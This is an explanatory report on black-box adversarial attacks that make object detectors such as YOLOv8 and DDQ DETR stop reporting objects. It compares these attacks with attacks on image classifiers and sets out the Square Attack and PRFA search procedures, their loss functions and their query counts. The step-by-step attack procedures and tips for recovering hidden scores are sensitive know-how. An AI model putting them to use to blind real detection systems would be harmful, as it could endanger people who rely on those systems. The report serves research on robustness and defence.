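# Black-box attacks that make object detectors miss objects, and how they differ from attacks on image classifiers

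## How detectors report objects and how a black-box attacker queries them

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a rectangle marking the object's location (the bounding box), a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier instead gives the whole image one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

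An attacker can make an object detector or image classifier give a wrong output by making particular changes to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on detectors by whether they aim to make the detector report objects that do not exist, label objects wrongly, run more slowly, or miss objects that are there. The survey calls the last goal "object vanishing". In this report, suppression means changing an image so that a detector no longer reports an object it reported before. The victim model is the detector or classifier under attack.

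A black-box attacker cannot see inside the victim model. The attacker submits an image, reads the output, alters the image and submits it again. Each submission is called a query. The attack's success depends on how much the attacker can learn from each output about what to try next, which depends on how the detector turns its internal numbers into a short list of boxes. YOLOv8 and DDQ, two detectors that researchers have attacked, do this differently.

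### One image through YOLOv8

Ultralytics, a company that develops detection software, released YOLOv8 in January 2023. It never published a formal paper on the model, so descriptions of it rely on the code and documentation. YOLOv8 is a one-stage detector, meaning it predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in one pass. It comes in five sizes, from YOLOv8n (nano) to YOLOv8x (extra-large), and the standard versions recognise the 80 classes of MS-COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs.

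Suppose YOLOv8 is given a photograph of a dog in a street, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8* explains that the network makes predictions on three grids laid over the image, with 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. Each grid is mainly for objects of a different size. Together the grids have 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells, and the network makes a prediction for every cell, whether or not an object is there. Each prediction consists of 84 numbers, which NVIDIA's *YOLOv8* page breaks down as four for the box and 80 for the classes. The network therefore outputs 705,600 numbers for this photograph, nearly all of them for cells with no object.

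A function maps each class score to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the others, so the 80 scores at a location need not add up to 1. Over a patch of asphalt, they can all be close to zero. Earlier YOLO versions also predicted an "objectness" score, which estimated whether a box held any object, and Nguyen and colleagues describe lowering it as a way to make objects vanish. YOLOv8 dropped the objectness score, so an attacker has to lower the class scores instead.

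The software then discards most of the predictions. In Ultralytics' published code, the first filter drops the box at each location if the highest of its 80 class scores is below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default. Perhaps a dozen boxes remain, most of them around the dog.

YOLOv8 produces several boxes for one dog because of how it is trained. For each real object, the training procedure ranks locations by a combination of class score and box fit, and treats a group of the best ones as correct. Neighbouring locations therefore learn to predict boxes for the same object. Removing the duplicates requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap, usually intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. An example in the Ultralytics code uses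 two 10-by-10 boxes, the second shifted by 5 pixels both across and down. They share 25 square pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 25 = 175, so their IoU is 0.14. Even two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 0.33.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to clear up the duplicates. (The word "suppression" in the name refers to this ordinary clean-up step and has nothing to do with an attack.) The procedure is short:

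1. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
2. Keep the box with the highest score.
3. Discard every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit.
4. Go back to step 2 with the boxes that are left, until none are.

If the best dog box scores 0.88 and its neighbours score 0.84, 0.79 and 0.51, the detector reports only the first. The others don't appear in the output, but if an attacker lowers the best box's score, the box scoring 0.84 can replace it.

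NMS normally works within each class. The code shifts the boxes of each class by a different large distance, so a "dog" box can never discard a "cat" box on the same animal. The default IoU limit has changed over time. Ultralytics now gives 0.5, while an older copy of the documentation on DagsHub, a code-hosting site, gives 0.7. Two experiments on "YOLOv8 with default settings" may therefore have run slightly different detectors.

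The user receives a final list of at most 300 detections, each with four box coordinates, one score and one class number. The list omits the other 79 class scores at each detection's location and all information about locations that failed a filter.

### One image through DDQ DETR

An end-to-end detector learns to output one box per object, so its output does not need NMS. DETR (2020) introduced this approach. Instead of a grid, it has a set of internal vectors, each of which yields one candidate object. Researchers call these vectors "queries", but we call them "object queries" throughout to distinguish them from the attacker's queries.

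DETR has only a few hundred object queries. In *Dense Distinct Query for End-to-End Object Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this is too few to catch every object, but that simply adding more introduces near-copies that interfere with training. When they increased the object queries in Sparse R-CNN, another end-to-end detector, from 300 to 7,000, its mAP (the standard accuracy measure, explained below) rose only from 0.394 to 0.406. When they also filtered out the near-copies, it reached 0.431. Their own design, DDQ, also uses many object queries that differ from one another. It has three versions, DDQ FCN, DDQ R-CNN and DDQ DETR, the last of which is described next.

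The network first computes feature maps of the photograph, grids of numbers that describe the image at several scales. Every point on these maps becomes an object query. An image of 800 by 800 pixels gives more than 10,000 queries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 13,343 in *What Are Expected Queries in End-to-End Object Detection?*, an earlier version of the work. A lightweight network gives each query a provisional box and class scores.

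The detector then runs class-agnostic NMS with an IoU limit of 0.8. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.detectors.ddq_detr*, a public implementation, gives all boxes the same dummy label before running NMS, so a box can suppress another of a different class. The 900 highest-scoring boxes that remain pass through six refining stages, in which the object queries exchange information, draw on the feature maps again and adjust their boxes and scores. The detector repeats NMS before each stage, because boxes that started apart may have moved onto the same dog.

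After the sixth stage, the prediction step in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.dense_heads.ddq_detr_head* outputs the final boxes of the object queries that passed the last check, without further NMS.

The output still has one confident box per dog because the detector is trained with one-to-one matching. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with one object query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. All other object queries get the label "background", even those at almost the same location. The network therefore learns to give one candidate per object a high score and its neighbours low scores.

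This is also where near-copies do damage, and Zhang and colleagues show it with a short calculation. Take two identical object queries that both give the dog a probability p. The matching labels one as "dog" and the other as "background", so the training error is −log(p) − log(1 − p). With a single object query it would be −log(p). The ratio of the two gradients, that is, of the pushes that training gives to p, is

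1 − p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.25, the push towards "dog" has two-thirds of its normal strength. At p = 0.5 it is zero, and above that it reverses, so training lowers the detector's confidence in a dog it had found. Removing one of the two copies beforehand avoids the conflict.

An "end-to-end" detector can therefore still contain NMS. Zhang and colleagues consider DDQ DETR end-to-end because it runs NMS inside the network, before the refining stages, and does so in training as well as in use. DDQ DETR's looser IoU limit also makes a difference. Two 10-by-10 boxes shifted sideways by 2 pixels have an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67. If both had the same label, YOLOv8 with a limit of 0.5 would discard the lower-scoring box, while DDQ DETR would let both through and depend on its training to keep one score low.

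DDQ DETR depends on the step much less than ATSS, a conventional detector that uses NMS on its output. In one comparison, DDQ DETR's mAP falls from 0.513 with the limit at 0.8 to 0.507 without the filtering, while ATSS's falls from 0.395 to 0.196 without NMS.

The two families now overlap. YOLO26, which Ultralytics now recommends for new projects, can produce its output with or without NMS. According to Ultralytics, the version with NMS is the default because it is slightly more accurate (an mAP of 0.409 against 0.401 for the smallest model, YOLO26n), and users who want more speed can switch to the version without it.

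### Measuring a detector: precision, recall and mAP

Most papers on attacks report how far the detector's mAP falls. To calculate mAP, evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew. A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right label, its IoU with a real object's box reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.50, and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that object. Any other predicted box is a false positive. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

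Take one class, "dog", two real dogs, and three predicted boxes with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The first and third each fit a dog, and the second is on a dustbin. Going down the list from the highest score gives:

| Score of box | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | false positive | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
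| 0.40 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By the usual convention, the precision used at each recall is the highest the detector achieves at that recall or higher. Here it is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50 and 0.67 above that, so AP is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

AP uses the scores only to rank the boxes. If the box on the dustbin had scored 0.30, it would have ranked last and AP would have been 1.00. Halving all three scores would leave AP at 0.83.

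The COCO version of the measure repeats this at ten IoU limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results, so boxes that fit tightly score higher. Suppose the first dog box has an IoU of 0.93 with its dog and the third box has an IoU of 0.72. At the five limits from 0.50 to 0.70, both count as true positives and AP is 0.83. At the four limits from 0.75 to 0.90, only the first box counts and AP is 0.50. At 0.95, neither box counts and AP is 0. The average is (5 × 0.83 + 4 × 0.50 + 0) / 10 = 0.62. The detector's mAP is the mean of this average over all 80 classes.

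On this scale, YOLOv8n has an mAP of 0.373 on COCO's validation images and YOLOv8x has 0.539. DDQ DETR's best configuration with a short training run and a mid-sized image network (ResNet-50) reaches 0.521. Papers often multiply these values by 100 and print 37.3 or 52.1. Some also report only the value at the single IoU limit of 0.50, which is always higher. For the same DDQ DETR, it is 0.689. The validation set has about 5,000 images with an average of seven objects each, so a typical image contains several objects for an attacker to hide from the detector.

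The evaluation also includes low-confidence boxes that users would not see. A copy of the YOLO documentation on DagsHub gives a confidence threshold of 0.001 for measuring mAP and 0.25 for ordinary use, so an object can disappear from the reported list while its box still counts towards mAP.

### What the attacker can see and how much may change

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know about the victim model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the network's weights, and can therefore compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the dog's score, and by how much. One pass through the network gives this information for the whole image. A grey-box attacker knows only some of the model's details, for instance the architecture but not the weights.

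A black-box attacker has no access to the victim model's gradients and must rely on its output. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the boxes, labels and confidence scores. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees the boxes and labels but not the scores, as with a product that only draws labelled boxes on a picture. If a change to the image lowers a dog's confidence score from 0.88 to 0.86, a score-based attacker knows that it helped, while a label-only attacker sees no difference until the detector stops reporting the dog.

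Some black-box attackers also use a surrogate model, a detector of their own on which they can compute gradients. They prepare the changes on the surrogate and hope that the victim has similar weaknesses. This can save many queries, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that the saving doesn't account for the work of training the surrogate.

A score-based attacker gets less information from a detector than from a classifier. The classifiers that Andriushchenko and colleagues attack return a score for every class on every query. YOLOv8's standard output gives only one score for each box that survives filtering, and none for the discarded boxes.

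The attacker must also keep the changes to the image within a limit, since anyone could hide a dog by painting over it. Researchers mostly use two kinds of limit. One is the L-infinity limit, which caps the largest change to any one color value in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.05, no value may change by more than 0.05, or about 12 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. All the values may change at once, so the result is a faint texture over the whole picture.

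An L0 limit caps how many pixels an attacker may change, but not by how much. A 640 by 640 image has 409,600 pixels, so an attacker who may alter 1 per cent of them can turn 4,096 pixels bright green. Those pixels hold 12,288 colour values, and readers need to check whether a paper's L0 figure counts pixels or colour values. There is no fair way to convert between an L0 limit and a limit on the size of the change, because both people and detectors respond differently to 4,096 bright dots than to a faint texture across the whole image.

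### Random search on a classifier

Without a gradient, the simplest thing an attacker can do is to try a random change and see whether it helps. Square Attack, a score-based attack on image classifiers, does little more than that, and several design choices make it fast. It needs one number to push down. For an image whose correct class is y, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the loss

L = (score of class y) − (highest score of any other class).

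If a classifier gives a photograph 0.80 for "dog" and 0.12 for "wolf", the loss is 0.68. Once it drops below zero another class has the highest score and the attack has succeeded. In the version with an L-infinity limit, here 0.05, the attack runs like this:

1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by the full 0.05 at random. Submit the image and compute the loss.
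2. **Propose a change.** Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether the whole square should sit 0.05 above or 0.05 below the original image. Cut off any values that would leave the range from 0 to 1.
3. **Query.** Submit the changed image and compute the new loss.
4. **Keep or discard.** If the loss has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
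5. **Repeat** from step 2 until the label changes or the budget of queries runs out.

In the example, a first square might change the scores to 0.74 for "dog" and 0.15 for "wolf". The loss is now 0.59, so the attacker keeps the square. A second might bring "dog" back up to 0.77 and leave "wolf" unchanged, so the attacker drops it. If the classifier returns all its scores, the attacker still learns from that query that this square, with these colours, raises the loss.

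The squares shrink as the attack goes on. At first each covers 5 per cent of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The attack halves this share after 10 queries, again after 50, and then at further fixed points. Near the end of a 10,000-query budget, the squares measure about 3 by 3 pixels. The attack uses the large squares to find the rough shape of a working change, then adjusts it with smaller ones.

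The shape of the changed area affects how many queries the attack needs. Image networks of this type scan the picture with small square filters, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, the filter fits entirely inside a square at the most positions. In their tests on ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares of uniform colour, compared with 401 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered at random, each with its own random sign.

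The average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 comes from a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The attack never failed on this model, and the median was only 11 queries, so a minority of difficult images raised the average considerably. Inception v3 required more queries, 197 on average, and the attack failed on 0.3 per cent of images. On VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half the images. All these counts are for the easier goal of causing any wrong label.

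The attacker can run the same loop on a detector by changing only the loss. A detector doesn't return a fixed set of class scores to subtract from one another, so the attacker has to compute the loss from a list of boxes. That list can grow or shrink with every query, and the attacker can no longer see a box's score once it falls below the confidence threshold.

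## Why removing detections is harder than changing a class label

Square Attack stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer. Its goal is to find a changed image x′, within the limit on changes, such that

f_k(x′) > f_y(x′) for at least one class k other than y,

where f_k is the score of class k and y is the correct class. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so there are 999 wrong answers and any of them will do. This condition is the same as a loss below zero, and it is still the usual test. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from score-based attacks, counts an attack as successful once the loss is negative and as failed if the query budget runs out first.

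For a detector, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, known as PRFA, write the goal as a condition on pairs. Let g_m be the true box of object m and y_m its label, and let b_n and c_n be the box and label of the n-th detection in the changed image. The attack succeeds completely if

IoU(b_n, g_m) < 0.5 or c_n ≠ y_m, for every detection n and every object m.

Under this condition, an attack fails if even one detection still fits an object and has the right label. The condition is looser than suppression, because it counts a dog that the detector now labels "sheep" as a success, even though the detector still finds the animal.

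Song, Ko and Jung (2025), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, count boxes instead. Their attacker tries to maximise n(x) − n(x′), where n(x) is the number of boxes with a confidence score above 0.5. By this measure, the relabelled dog still counts as detected if its new label scores above 0.5, and an attack that hides six objects out of seven scores six.

The two goals also differ in how far the scores must move. A classifier shown a dog is already wrong if it gives "dog" 0.45 and "wolf" 0.46. With YOLOv8's default settings, a detector that gives the dog 0.45 still reports it, because the score has to fall below the confidence threshold of 0.25.

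Even a strong attack often fails when it has to remove every object. Suppose an attack removes each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In an image with ten objects, it removes all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so at least one object is still detected in about two images in three. With seven objects, the average in COCO, the probability of removing them all is 0.48. To remove all ten objects in 90% of images, the attack would have to remove each one with probability 0.99.

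Assuming independence is a simplification, because one set of pixel changes acts on all the objects at once. The chance of an empty scene would be 0.9 if the ten objects always vanished or survived together, and zero if exactly one object survived in every image. The removal rate is 0.9 in all of these cases, so a high removal rate doesn't show how often an attack clears the whole scene.

### A discarded box takes over

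The conditions above apply to every candidate box, including those the attacker never sees. In the earlier YOLOv8 example, NMS kept the dog box scoring 0.88 and discarded three neighbours, the highest of which scored 0.84. If an attack lowers the first box's score to 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged, the confidence filter drops that box and NMS keeps the one scoring 0.84. The user sees the dog's box move by a few pixels and its score fall by 0.04.

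Liang and colleagues name these replacement boxes in the PRFA paper as one of the two main obstacles to attacking a detector. In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) say the boxes are why attacks that only suppress correct detections do poorly. Their attack also encourages false detections to block the replacements.

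Neighbouring boxes cover nearly the same pixels, so their scores probably often fall together, and an attacker may not have to lower each one separately. But the attacker sees only the highest score in the group. If a change lowers the second and third boxes to 0.40 and 0.35 while the first stays at 0.88, the output is the same. A random search that keeps only visible improvements discards that change, even though it would have been useful later.

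White-box attackers have the same problem with replacements, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) show a way around it in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each one. Attacking only the roughly 300 regions proposed for the original image was unreliable, because the changed image could lead to new proposals that the network still classified correctly. They therefore raised the IoU limit of the NMS in the proposal step from 0.70 to 0.90, which left about 3,000 regions. They kept those that overlapped a real object and scored above 0.1 for its class, then used gradients to push them all towards wrong labels together. At each step they targeted only the regions that the network still classified correctly.

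For the version of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 network trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, mAP fell from 0.691 to 0.059. Randomly shuffling the same pixel changes left mAP at 0.687, so the damage came from their pattern. The attack in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also targets a dense set of regions. The large number of boxes was therefore not a major barrier to an attacker who could see them all and compute gradients, but a black-box attacker can't do either.

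Simpler strategies also have drawbacks. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which searches for the best place to put an adversarial patch, considers attacking only the highest-scoring box, but the search becomes unstable because the highest-scoring box keeps changing. Attacking all the boxes equally is no better for placing the patch, because most boxes fit the object badly and steer the search towards poor positions.

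### The list changes between queries

A classifier returns its scores in a fixed order, so the attacker can subtract the old "dog" score from the new one. A detector's list, usually sorted by confidence, can change in both order and length. Here is an invented example:

| Place in list | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog 0.88 | person 0.83 |
| 2 | person 0.81 | dog 0.70 |
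| 3 | car 0.62 | car 0.60 |
| 4 | – | dog 0.31 |

The person's score rose by 0.02 and the dog's fell by 0.18, but subtracting row by row would suggest that the person's score fell by 0.11. The attacker also has to decide what the fourth box is. It could be another dog in the background, or a loose second box on the same dog that overlaps the first too little for NMS to discard it.

Attackers usually match detections to objects using the IoU of their boxes. With N detections and M objects, this takes N × M comparisons, and Liang and colleagues reduce the number by comparing only boxes and objects of the same class. The comparisons run on the attacker's own computer and use no queries, but they introduce error. If a box drifts until its IoU with the dog falls from 0.52 to 0.49, the attacker's loss counts the dog as missed, although anyone looking at the picture would still see a box on it.

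MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, avoid matching. They pick the class with the highest score in the clean image and track only the highest score for that class. This is simple and robust, but in a photograph of two dogs, lowering the score of the less certain one does not change the score the attacker tracks.

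### No score below the threshold

A classifier that returns all its scores still reports the score for "dog" however low it gets, but a detector returns only the boxes that score above a confidence threshold. MohajerAnsari and colleagues set a class's score to 0 when the detector returns no box for it, which is sensible but makes the score drop abruptly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the score the attacker sees can drop from 0.26 straight to 0, and a dog scored 0.24 looks the same as one scored 0.01.

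This matters most in a scene with several objects. Suppose the attacker has lowered the dog's score to 0.24 and moves on to a car. The next few changes lower the car's score but each raises the dog's slightly, and the attacker finds out only when the detector reports the dog again at 0.27. An attacker who could see the hidden score could have rejected those changes or lowered the dog's score further before moving on.

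Liang and colleagues place this setting between score-based and label-only attacks, since a detector returns so few of its scores. The attacker loses less if the service lets users choose the confidence threshold. An attacker can then set it to 0.001, the value evaluators use when they measure YOLO's mAP, and get most of the missing scores back.

### Which obstacles apply to DDQ DETR

DDQ DETR does not apply NMS to its final output, so there are no boxes discarded at that stage that could replace the one under attack. If an attacker lowers the score of the highest-scoring box for an object, the next box is probably already below the threshold because of the one-to-one training.

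One candidate box can still replace another inside the network, during the NMS that Zhang and colleagues placed before each refining stage. If changes to the image lower the score of the leading candidate for a dog early on, a neighbour that NMS would have removed can survive and go through the remaining stages instead. The attacker would see an ordinary dog box in a slightly different position. This follows from the design, but how often it happens under attack is an open question.

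The matching problem applies fully to DDQ DETR, which chooses its 900 object queries afresh for each image. The object query that produced the dog in one image may have a different position in the set for the attacker's next image, or may not exist. As with YOLOv8, the loss of feedback depends on the interface, because a service that reports only boxes scoring above 0.25 withholds the other scores whichever detector it runs.

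### The argument from the number of candidates

Liang and colleagues name the number of candidate boxes as the second main obstacle. Two pixels at opposite corners define a box, so the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, or O(d²) for an image with d pixels. They give O(d) for classification and conclude that attacking a detector is very resource-intensive.

The comparison grew out of one by Xie and colleagues between detection and segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. For an image with K pixels, they counted O(K²) possible boxes in detection, O(K) pixels in segmentation, and one target, the whole image, in classification. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the same three counts.

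Real detectors consider far fewer boxes than an image could contain, and the number does not grow with the square of the number of pixels. A 640 by 640 image contains about 42 billion possible boxes, but YOLOv8 makes predictions at 8,400 locations. Doubling both sides of the image multiplies the number of possible boxes by sixteen but the number of YOLOv8 locations only by four, to 33,600, in proportion to the number of pixels. *DPatch* (2018) puts the number of regions in Faster R-CNN at about 20,000. DDQ DETR refines 900 object queries, and the original DETR has a few hundred regardless of image size.

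Removing detections is harder than changing a class label because the attacker has many targets instead of one. The targets that matter are the candidate boxes close to real objects, perhaps a few dozen in a typical photograph. The attacker doesn't need a separate query for each candidate, since one query runs the image through the whole network and tests the change against all of them. The attacker can also alter the same pixels whether the image goes to a detector or a classifier.

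### Query counts on classifiers and detectors

Published query counts suggest that removing detections is harder than changing a class label. In the ImageNet test described earlier, Square Attack's averages ranged from 31 queries on VGG-16-BN to 197 on Inception v3. Liang and colleagues report that it averaged 3,192 to 3,786 queries on the detectors YOLOv3, FCOS, ATSS and Faster R-CNN. Both teams used an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

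The ratio of these averages doesn't measure how much harder detectors are to attack. The classifier runs stop at the first wrong label, while the detector runs optimize a loss summed over all the boxes and objects in the scene. The averages also cover different runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues include only successful attacks. Liang and colleagues stopped Square Attack at 4,000 queries and evidently counted runs that reached the limit, since some of the weaker attacks in their comparison average exactly their limit.

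Including failed runs can greatly change the average number of queries. If one run in five succeeds after 100 queries and the other four stop at the 4,000-query limit, the average is 3,220 over all runs but 100 over successful runs alone. The averages on the four detectors are close enough to the limit to suggest that many runs never reached their goal. If so, the number of queries needed to clear those scenes is unknown and could be higher than the averages.

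Song and colleagues ran one attack on both kinds of model and found a smaller gap. The attack averaged 442 to 613 queries on six classifiers and 1,254 to 1,690 on the detectors YOLOv8n and DDQ DETR. Even here, the type of model wasn't the only difference, since they let the attack change more pixels in most of the detector runs and let it go longer without progress before restarting its search.

### When the attacker wants less

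Removing detections is harder mostly because the attacker has to clear a whole scene. If the attacker needs to hide only one pedestrian, the ten-object calculation does not apply and the other boxes do not matter. Replacement boxes and missing scores are still a problem, but only around that pedestrian.

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, tested Square Attack on YOLOv11 with COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. The attack removed the box in 27.7 per cent of the images, using 274 queries on average, and changed its label in only 5.4 per cent, using 840. Removal was easier than relabelling here, so the claim that removing detections is harder than changing a label holds only for a classifier's label. This is probably because YOLO detectors score each class independently. An attacker can remove a dog's box by pushing the "dog" score below the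 threshold, but to relabel the box, the attacker must also push another class's score above it. In a classifier whose scores add up to 1, lowering the "dog" score raises the total for the other classes.

The 27.7 per cent can't be compared with Square Attack's near-perfect success rate on ImageNet classifiers, because Navaratnarajah and colleagues allowed much smaller changes to the image. Under the same limit, the attack added a false detection in 79.2 per cent of images. Adding a false detection, like fooling a classifier, takes only one success. YOLOv8 computes 8,400 × 80 = 672,000 class scores for a 640 by 640 image, and the attacker needs to raise only one of them above the threshold.

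## PRFA: random rectangles against YOLOv3 and three other detectors

Liang and colleagues designed the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) to address the two obstacles they had named, replacement boxes and the large number of candidates. They presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2021. They called it the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors, although Evaporate Attack, covered in a later section, is older. PRFA is a score-based attack that runs the same kind of random search as Square Attack, with a loss for detectors and three changes to how it proposes squares.

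### The loss

Let s_n be the confidence score of detection n. For each detection n and each real object m of the same class, the attack adds one term to the loss:

- IoU(b_n, g_m), if s_n is at least 0.90
- λ · s_n, if s_n is below 0.90

The weight λ balances the two terms. While the detector gives the dog a very high confidence score, the attacker tries to push the box off the dog. If a change leaves the score at 0.95 but cuts the IoU from 0.90 to 0.75, the loss falls by 0.15 and the attacker keeps the change. Once the score drops below 0.90, the box's position no longer matters and the attacker tries to lower the score.

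The second term is simplified here. The published formula subtracts the highest score of any other class from s_n, as Square Attack does, but an attacker who sees only the top score can't compute that difference. In the accompanying text, Liang and colleagues say only that the attack optimises the top score.

The switch at 0.90 can make the search reject a helpful change. With λ = 1, a box with a score of 0.91 and an IoU of 0.80 adds 0.80 to the loss. If a change lowers the score to 0.89, the box adds 0.89 instead. The loss has gone up, so the attacker discards the change. How often this happens depends on λ.

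The loss can also be low when detections haven't been suppressed, because an object that the detector relabels drops out of the sum, and a confident box that has shifted off its object adds little to it. The attacker also needs the true boxes g_m. Outside an experiment, the attacker has to draw them by hand or use the detector's output on the clean image.

### How the search proposes changes

With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, one run goes like this:

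1. **Mark the search area.** Take the boxes that the victim model reports and search only there.
2. **Place the squares.** Choose four random positions at first, and later two, then one. Each square covers 5 per cent of the image to begin with, about 143 by 143 pixels in an image of 640 by 640.
3. **Flip half of each square.** Shift the square's values by 0.05, then reverse the sign of the shift in one half, split either horizontally or vertically.
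4. **Query**, and keep the new squares only if the loss has fallen, as in Square Attack.
5. **Repeat** with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule. After 2,000 queries they are about 25 pixels wide.

The idea of restricting the search area came from white-box attacks. Liang and colleagues plotted the changes made by two gradient-based attacks and found the largest ones along the outlines of objects and at a few critical points on them. They also noticed that Square Attack's changes gathered around the objects after many queries, so starting there should save effort. They considered taking the search area from other models, such as Mask R-CNN and RepPoints, but all their reported PRFA results use only the victim model's own output.

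The flip goes against what worked on classifiers. Square Attack's average query count on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 93 when Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with rectangles, and to 153 when they gave every pixel in a square its own random sign. Liang and colleagues argue that detectors are different. In their experiments, disturbing two parts of an object differently was more likely to make the detector assign them to separate boxes, breaking up the original box. They also offer a derivation, but it assumes that all the pixels of one object within a square respond alike, so the ablation below is better evidence for the flip.

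The PRFA paper gives a convergence argument for trying several squares at once. The error bound after Q queries shrinks in proportion to 1/√Q with one square per query, and roughly 1/√(QP) with P squares, so four squares would reach about the same bound as one square with four times as many queries. The argument borrows a result about averaging P separate estimates of a gradient, but PRFA gets one loss value for all four squares together, and a single harmful square can cause the attacker to reject three useful ones. The published schedule also cuts the number of squares from four to two after 20 queries and to one after 100, so PRFA tries one square at a time for almost all of a 4,000-query run.

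### The attacks PRFA was up against

Liang and colleagues gave four attacks from image classification the same detector loss. Square Attack needed few other changes. NES, which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced as an attack on classifiers, estimates the gradient by querying copies of the image with random noise added and seeing which noise lowers the loss, then takes a step in the estimated direction. ZO-SignSGD also estimates a gradient but uses only the sign of each value. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as a version of ZO-SignSGD.

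SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), searches for whether to raise or lower the pixel values in each block of the image by the full limit, without estimating the gradient's size. It then divides the blocks into smaller ones. This is efficient on classifiers, averaging 129 queries on ResNet-50 in the test by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

The PRFA paper attacks YOLOv3 with a DarkNet-53 network, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, ATSS, and FCOS, which predicts boxes without starting from preset box shapes. There is some doubt about which networks ATSS and FCOS used. The PRFA paper lists ResNet-50 for FCOS, but the 2022 follow-up by Liang and colleagues, which repeats the same figures, lists ResNeXt-101 for FCOS and ResNet-101 for ATSS.

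All attacks ran on the first 100 images of the COCO validation set, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image (4,040 for ZO-SignSGD). Each cell gives the mAP after the attack, followed by the average number of queries.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NES | 0.41 / 3,958 | 0.49 / 4,000 | 0.52 / 4,000 | 0.53 / 4,000 |
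| ZO-SignSGD | 0.39 / 3,958 | 0.49 / 4,040 | 0.52 / 4,040 | 0.52 / 4,040 |
| SignHunter | 0.39 / 3,911 | 0.39 / 3,987 | 0.40 / 3,852 | 0.27 / 3,633 |
| Square Attack | 0.25 / 3,192 | 0.28 / 3,786 | 0.23 / 3,505 | 0.21 / 3,578 |
| PRFA | 0.24 / 2,949 | 0.21 / 3,331 | 0.20 / 3,500 | 0.23 / 3,395 |

NES and ZO-SignSGD hardly work. Both use many queries per step and, unlike random search, need a smooth loss. The loss here jumps whenever a box crosses the 0.90 threshold or leaves the list, which probably makes their gradient estimates inaccurate.

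The largest gap in the table is between these two methods and Square Attack. PRFA's own improvements add much less. It beats Square Attack by 0.07 on Faster R-CNN, 0.03 on ATSS and 0.01 on YOLOv3, but trails it by 0.02 on FCOS. The follow-up paper adds four detectors. PRFA leads by 0.04 on DetectoRS, 0.02 on GFL and 0.01 on YOLOX, and the two methods score the same on CenterNet. PRFA's average lead across all eight detectors is 0.02. In a later test on YOLOv11, Navaratnarajah and colleagues found PRFA less effective than Square Attack at removing single objects, with a rate of 17.7 per cent compared with 27.7 per cent.

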